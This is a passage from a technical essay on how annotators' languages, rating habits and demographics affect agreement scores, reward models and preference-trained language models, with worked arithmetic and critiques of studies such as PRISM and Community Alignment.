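where *a* is the score that a neutral opinion receives and *b* is how strongly the score responds to a change of opinion. Researchers test invariance in steps, using several questions about the same opinion. They check that the questions belong together in every group, then require *b* to be equal across groups, then *a* as well. If a requirement makes the model fit clearly worse, invariance fails at that step. Equal values of *b* allow researchers to compare gaps between answers across languages. Comparing average scores also requires equal values of *a*.

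The reward model that passed far more Ukrainian than English answers at one cutoff still picked the better answer most of the time in both languages, so it behaved like a rater with a different *a*. Testing people this way usually takes hundreds of respondents per group, so three annotators per language are far too few.

People's habits in using a rating scale, whatever the question, can also distort the test's results. *Modified Logistic Regression Approaches to Eliminating the Impact of Response Styles* distinguishes an extreme style, in which people favour the two ends of a scale, from a mild style, in which they avoid them. According to *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles*, Americans may choose the ends of some scales more often than Japanese respondents do. Individualism may not explain this difference, because *Cultural Bias in Parent Reports* cites a study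 in which people from more collectivist settings gave more extreme answers. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* links collectivism both to extreme answers and to answers near the middle of the scale, and reports that older and less educated Americans tend to agree with whatever a statement says. A developer therefore can't correct ratings based on a country's reputation, and has to measure the annotators' own habits.

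Differences in how people use rating scales can change a study's conclusion. One survey of 45 countries found that people reported more intense love in more developed countries up to a point, after which the trend reversed. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, reanalysed the data with a model that let countries differ in how readily people chose the ends of the nine-point scale. The estimated curve shrank by about a third and its margin of error included the possibility of no curve, so the data no longer establish the original finding, though it may still be true.

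*Correcting for Extreme Response Style* (Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2023) compared two common models and found that they define extreme responding in substantially different ways, so researchers have to choose between definitions when they correct for it. Ulitzsch and colleagues recommend trying several corrections and reporting how much the result changes. Asking annotators to choose between two answers avoids much of the problem because there are no end points to favour, but the problem returns if the options include "much better" and "slightly better".

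### How consistent AI judges are

Researchers can easily give an AI judge the same content in many languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five models from 2024 or earlier on five kinds of task in 25 languages. They measured agreement by treating the same model as a separate annotator in each language. They report an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3 in their summary, but their detailed results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5.

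These kappas understate the judges' consistency, because every answer in the test was correct and the labels were again one-sided. On questions in 11 languages, GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14, while GPT-4o accepted 92% and had a kappa of 0.37. These figures imply that GPT-3.5 gave matching verdicts in two randomly chosen languages 96% of the time, and GPT-4o 91%. GPT-4o therefore had the higher kappa even though its verdict changed between languages more often. Neither kappa nor the rate of matching verdicts shows which model was the better judge, since a model that called every answer correct would have had a perfect score on this test.

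*When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports both accuracy and consistency across languages, which it measures with kappa. The paper's basic judge was right 63% of the time on a reading test, with a kappa of 0.20, and 56% of the time on a set of exam questions, with a kappa of 0.55. One method for improving the judge raised accuracy on five of six datasets but lowered kappa on four. A judge can make the same mistake in every language, so consistency can't replace a check against human verdicts.

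Haznitrama and Oh ran such a check on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model judged that Indonesian translations met 70% of their requirements and Korean ones 61%. Adjusting these figures using the annotators' verdicts raised them to 84% and 80%, and narrowed the gap between the languages from 9 points to 4. The adjusted figures may be too high, because annotators who couldn't see the original line would have missed some errors in meaning.

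### What to report for each language

For each language, a dataset should include the number of annotators, the number of items they judged in common, and whether annotators in other languages judged the same items. It should also include raw agreement and the share of each label, so readers can see when kappa is low because most items received the same label. Agreement for each pair of annotators shows whether one person is responsible for a low score. Readers also need to know how the annotators learned the task and in what language they read the instructions.

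An overall agreement figure doesn't show how agreement varies by language. Alam and colleagues report agreement of 0.84, on an index where 1 is perfect, for a human-labelled test in six languages. Their main results break this down by task but not by language, so the average could hide weak agreement in Assamese or Nepali. Conrad and colleagues released every annotator's labels, so others can calculate agreement figures the paper leaves out.

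Each agreement score also needs a margin of error. With 50 items and two annotators, raw agreement of 86% has a margin of about 10 points either way. The margin for kappa is much wider. By the usual approximation, the kappa of 0.45 for Portuguese in CALQUE could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and the 0.61 for Japanese anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.85, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

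Even these margins are too narrow for comparing languages. As Wong and colleagues point out, they account for variation in the items sampled but not in the annotators. In Swiss4Arg, three people labelled thousands of Italian segments, which made the agreement score very precise for that group, but the score would probably have been much higher if one of them had been replaced. One unusual annotator in a group of three affects two of the three pairwise comparisons. A group of two has only one comparison, so it cannot show which annotator is unusual.

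A project with three annotators can at least recalculate agreement with each person left out in turn and publish the range. Recruiting more annotators is better, even if each of them does less.

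## How the make-up of the annotator pool changes what a model learns

Replacing annotators can change both the labels and how closely people agree on them, so a model trained on the new labels may learn to give different answers.

### Who has annotated

OpenAI's 40 contractors for InstructGPT were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, about three-quarters were under 35. In OpenAssistant's survey of its volunteers, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26. Aya's contributors came from 119 countries, but 68.1% were male and more than two-thirds were aged 18 to 35.

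For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues sought a mixed group. They used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. In the United Kingdom and the United States, they matched their samples to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, Prolific's workers are concentrated in a few countries, so the researchers ran 33 separate national studies with quotas that gave each region a similar number of places. The full sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

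Each participant described their background and values, then held about six conversations with AI models. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something important to the participant, and two about something that people around them would disagree on. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and they were told to stay under about 50 words so that length would affect the scores less. Participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Every score is linked to a participant's profile, so other researchers can repeat an analysis with a different mix of people.

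The mix of annotators affected the topics of conversation as well as the scores. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. After controlling for conversation type, the researchers found that 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

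Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew groups from the census-matched samples, let each group pick its highest-rated model, and measured how well the choice suited other people. Groups of ten picked unpopular models more often than groups of 100 did. In the American data, groups of 100 men tended to make a worse choice for the population than groups of 100 people of both sexes. Groups of 100 White participants tended to make a slightly better choice for the population on average than representative groups of 100, but a worse one for people who weren't White.

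Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on screen, compared with 25% for a model picked at random. These groups were choosing between finished models, so training a model on their ratings could have a larger or smaller effect.

### The two-thirds threshold

The effect of changing a pool depends partly on the arithmetic of pooled votes. In the earlier example, 55% of annotators ranked answer A over B over C, 45% ranked B over C over A, and the reward model put B first. Now let the first group's share be *s*. With equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, the fitted scores have the same order as the average win rates:

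- A wins *s* of its comparisons with B and *s* of those with C, for an average of *s*.
- B wins 1 − *s* against A and everything against C, for an average of 1 − *s*/2.
- C wins 1 − *s* against A and nothing against B, for an average of (1 − *s*)/2.

A therefore comes first when *s* is greater than 1 − *s*/2, that is, when the first group makes up more than two-thirds of the annotators.

| First group's share | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Score of A minus score of B | First choice |
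|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 72.5% | −0.53 | B |
| 65% | 65% | 67.5% | −0.08 | B |
| 70% | 70% | 65% | 0.16 | A |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 0.70 | A |

Raising the first group's share from 10% to 60% would not change the first choice, but raising it from 65% to 70% would.

Reinforcement learning can magnify this small change. If the language model optimally balances reward against the penalty for drifting, its odds of writing A rather than B are its original odds multiplied by exp((*a* − *b*)/λ), where λ is the weight on the penalty. If the original odds were even and λ were 0.1, the model would choose A just under a third of the time after training on the 65% pool and 83% of the time after training on the 70% pool.

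Real annotators don't divide neatly into two groups, and most questions are probably far from such a tipping point. Changing the pool could therefore have a small average effect across thousands of prompts but reverse the answer to a few.

### Training the same models on different people's ratings

To test this directly, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt–answer pairs. The answers came from a model without safety training, sometimes instructed to reply as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy.

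The paper reports that men rated the answers "18% less toxic" than women did. This is an odds ratio of 0.82, so if a woman had a 50% chance of giving a rating above some point on the scale, a similar man would have about a 45% chance. For emotional awareness, the same conversion gives conservatives a 56% chance of rating above a point where liberals have a 50% chance, and Black participants a 59% chance where White participants have 50%. Americans and Germans didn't differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

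Members of the same group often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each of the six groups the researchers compared.

The researchers then trained seven models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each of two groups. They mostly used direct preference optimization (DPO). GPT-4o mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 and judged whether each answer showed emotional awareness. In separate runs, the researchers kept everyone's ratings but changed the rating scale, how they combined ratings, or the training method. The alternative to DPO was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and favours those with above-average rewards.

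Each row below compares two sets of trained models, and the first option did better every time.

| What changed | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale or two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| Every rating or a majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| White participants' ratings or Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
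| Liberals' ratings or conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| DPO or GRPO | Emotional awareness | 0.055 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices had stronger effects than demographic ones. For instance, they note that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But the 53% comes from comparing two reductions from an untrained starting point (0.242 and 0.158), while their demographic results are differences between two trained models. When all the effects are measured as differences between trained models, the raters' gender mattered nearly as much as the choice between a five-point and a two-point scale, less than half as much as the method of combining ratings, and a quarter as much as the training method.

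The technical comparisons also changed more than one thing at a time. The researchers made the two-point scale by merging the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, so the two-point models had less training data. Requiring full agreement gave the weakest result, a reduction of 0.039, but only about 15% of the answers met that requirement.

Majority voting reduced toxicity by 0.158, little more than keeping one person's rating for each answer (0.146). This is probably because three people using a five-point scale can easily give three different ratings, in which case the software chose one at random. Averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all separate. Since averaging removes the disagreement between raters, most of the benefit seems to come from using everybody's ratings, and much less from preserving that disagreement.

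The cause of the group effects is also unclear. DPO learns from which answer is rated higher, so a group that is only more lenient should produce the same model as a strict one. The groups must have ordered some answers differently, or some groups must have separated good answers from bad ones less clearly. For instance, a group that rates nearly everything as emotionally aware gives a model fewer contrasts to learn from.

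The outcome measure has a related weakness. The experiment used GPT-4o mini to score toxicity and emotional awareness, and nobody asked women, conservatives or Black participants whether they preferred the model trained on their own group's ratings. The lower score for emotional awareness after training on Black participants' feedback may mean that they wanted something the scoring didn't capture. The experiment shows that the source of the ratings can change a model's behaviour, but not that the change benefited the people who gave them.

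### Whose views models and reward models reflect

Other researchers have examined finished models to see which people they most resemble. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from Pew Research Center surveys and compared models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models with no feedback training were closest to lower-income, moderate and Christian respondents, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to liberal, well-educated and high-income ones. In 2024 Michael Ryan and colleagues found that preference training widened a gap in performance between American English and the English of India and Nigeria, though it also improved performance in several other languages. Both studies used older models, and neither changed the annotators while holding everything else constant.

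A 2025 study by Joel Mire and colleagues looked for the same patterns in reward models. The models were about 4 percentage points less accurate at predicting people's preferences when the text was in African American Language than when it was in White mainstream English, and they often scored the mainstream version higher. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward studied word choice in 2025 by imitating the feedback process. They found that people tended to prefer versions of a text containing certain words that language models overuse. This suggests that annotators' taste can affect a model's vocabulary, but it doesn't establish that a different pool of annotators would have chosen different words.

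Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on OpinionQA. Each model scored every possible answer to each survey question, and Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to 100% by extending the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two answers. Elle then measured how closely these shares matched each demographic group's answers. The overall closeness depended mainly on the reward model, but the order of the groups was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The seven models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Adding a description of a person to the prompt, such as "I was born as a female", made little difference.

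This looks like the reverse of Santurkar's result for feedback-trained models, and part of the explanation may be statistical. A reward model that scores four survey answers about equally gives each a share of about 25%. The group that matches it best will then be the one whose members are most evenly split, whatever they believe. A group that is 90% in favour of something will look badly represented even if the reward model isn't biased against that view.

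The consistency across models is also less surprising because three of the seven came from the OpenAssistant project. Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024 and plans to check newer models. Since the study compares finished reward models, it can't separate the influence of the annotators from that of the language models they were built from.

### Preferences that the answers never reveal

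Annotators can only express a preference between the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, even a perfectly representative pool's choices won't reveal this difference.

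To find out how often this happens, the researchers, most of them at Meta, first surveyed 15,000 people through YouGov, a nationally representative 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a toast, and picked one of four answers: the default from Meta's Llama 3.3, a balanced answer, and two from opposite ends of a scale of values.

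The analysis focused on two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. People within each country varied a great deal on both scales, while the five countries looked much alike. Nearly all of the 21 models that answered the same prompts in English were at the secular and self-expressive ends, in a region that contained only 41% of the people.

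That figure overstates how badly the models served people, because the main analysis excluded every case in which someone chose the default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Picking at random from the four answers would give 25%, so many people evidently liked the default, whether for its values or for its other qualities.

Leaving out those cases also makes individual scores noisy. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two scales, or seven per scale if evenly divided. An American who chose the default 61% of the time would have about three choices left on each scale. After three choices, someone who picked at random from the three non-default answers would score to one side of "balanced" 74% of the time. Some of the variation within countries may therefore be chance, and the survey didn't repeat prompts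 to measure how much.

The finding about the models doesn't depend on this. When the researchers drew four answers independently from a model, the set included a traditional answer for only 15% of prompts on average and a survival-oriented one for 30%. Independent draws are an inefficient way to find rare answers. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, four draws have a 15% chance (1 − 0.96⁴) of including at least one, and it would take about 40 draws to raise that chance to 80%.

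Their remedy, negatively correlated sampling, makes each answer less likely to resemble the others in its set. To do this, they asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The prompt didn't mention religion, security or either scale, but the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer to 53%.

They then tested whether models could learn more from such sets. Using PRISM's prompts, they had GPT-4o play an annotator who always chose the answer closest to one set of values, and trained Llama models on its choices. The table shows how often the trained 8-billion-parameter model expressed those values more strongly than the original, according to the same judge. All results are for DPO, and 50% means the model learned nothing.

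| Values to learn | Independent answers from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Deliberately different answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

One model with a better prompt was more useful than 21 models without it. The gains were smaller when the researchers showed a model ten examples instead of training it. In one such case, survival values with the smaller Llama, the varied answers did worse than PRISM's original ones (43% against 49%), so Zhang and colleagues overstate the result when they report an improvement for every method. GPT-4o is also a far more consistent annotator than any person, so the experiment shows what a model could learn from the answers but not how much it would learn from real people.

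The researchers used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The researchers instructed annotators to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. At least ten people compared the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can study how opinions differ. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM.

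### Whether other influences matter more

A developer could conclude from these results that the annotator pool deserves less attention than the written guidelines, the original training text or the choice of answers. The usual evidence for this view is OpenAI's test for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators outside the training groups 69.6% of the time, slightly below the 72.4% for annotators inside them. A separate set of annotators who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate as those who had.

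The test shows that the reward models hadn't just memorised the habits of particular annotators. But OpenAI had hired all five groups for the same project and given them the same instructions, so the models may not predict the choices of people from other backgrounds, such as retired farmers or Brazilian teenagers. The average accuracy could also obscure a few contested prompts on which a different pool would have preferred another response.

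Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, offer broader evidence against large group effects. They had three models label comments and emails for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, then compared the labels with those of individual human annotators in four datasets. At most, a model was about 5% more likely to agree with one demographic group than another. Which group the models agreed with more also varied by dataset. For example, they agreed more with White annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with annotators who weren't White in one of the toxicity datasets.

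The choice of model and the wording of the prompt generally predicted agreement better than the annotator's gender, race or education did. Disagreement among the human annotators was the best predictor, but this is almost a matter of arithmetic, since any label must contradict half of the annotators if they split evenly on a comment. Brown and colleagues sorted people into broad pairs of categories, such as White and non-White, which could cancel out differences between smaller groups. They also studied models as labellers, without training any on one group's labels, so their results don't contradict those of Ali and colleagues.

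Community Alignment's survey gives some support to the view that models' values come from the original training text. The 21 models came from several companies, which presumably used different annotators, but they expressed similar values in English. In Hindi, some of them shifted towards traditional and survival values. Switching language changes the text a model draws on but not its annotators. However, the companies may also have hired similar people or written similar guidelines, and the survey can't distinguish these explanations.

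The make-up of the pool can matter less when guidelines settle a question. If the rules put a correct answer above a polite one, a conservative and a liberal who both check the facts will usually choose the same answer. Such rules largely shift the influence of personal views to whoever writes them. Annotators can also interpret the same rules differently. Ali and colleagues gave all participants the same definition of toxicity, but men and women applied it differently.

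A more varied pool of annotators adds little if all the answers they choose from express the same values, and more varied answers add little if everyone in the pool would choose the same one. An experiment could vary both while keeping the starting model and guidelines the same. So far, Ali and colleagues have varied the annotators, while Zhang and colleagues have varied the answers and used a machine in place of human annotators.

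### How far reweighting can repair a pool

If a pool has the wrong mix, a developer can make some annotators' judgements count for more. Take 1,000 annotators with the same sex ratio as OpenAssistant's survey, or 891 men and 109 others. To give the two groups equal influence, each of the 109 must count about eight times as much as each man. The effective number of annotators is then

*N* = 1 / (891 × (0.5/891)² + 109 × (0.5/109)²) ≈ 390

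The weighted pool is about as informative as an unweighted pool of 390 people. This loss may be acceptable, since 109 people can still give a reasonable picture of their group's opinions.

Weighting works much less well for a group with few members in the pool. In a pool of 100 annotators, for example, five might come from a group that makes up a fifth of users. If 60% of that group prefer answer A, there is a 32% chance that most of the five prefer B. Weighting would amplify this error by counting each of them nearly five times as much as an annotator outside the group.

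Statisticians often handle small groups by blending a group's own average with the average for everybody. In the simplest version, a group of *n* people gets

weight on its own average = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

where *k* is the variance between people in the same group divided by the variance between groups. If people within a group vary 20 times as much as the groups do, five members give their own average a weight of only 20%. The estimate becomes steadier, but most of whatever made the group different disappears from it. Twenty members would raise the weight to 50%, so recruiting more people does what no formula can.

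Recruiting a balanced pool of annotators is hard even with a large budget. Zhang and colleagues paid $28 to $90 an hour and gave their vendor targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education, yet 69% of their Indian annotators were men. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. After a second round aimed at missing groups, the researchers selected a subset in each country that was better balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they gave up on balancing education.

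In France, selecting a more balanced subset of annotators raised the share of people over 55 from 7.7% of the full group of 505 to 17.3% of the subset of 225. Both percentages amount to about 39 people. The share rose because the researchers left out more than half of the annotators, so the subset contained no more information about older people than the full group did.

Selecting or weighting annotators cannot reveal the preferences of people who never joined. Community Alignment's annotators had to read instructions and explain their choices in English, so giving its Hindi speakers more weight wouldn't show what Hindi speakers who don't know English want. The older people who persevered with the software may also differ from those who gave up.

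Even with perfect weights, the result depends on how the votes are combined. Suppose users split 55 to 45, as in the original example, but annotators split 70 to 30. Weighting the annotators to match the users would change the reward model's first choice from A to B, even though most users prefer A.
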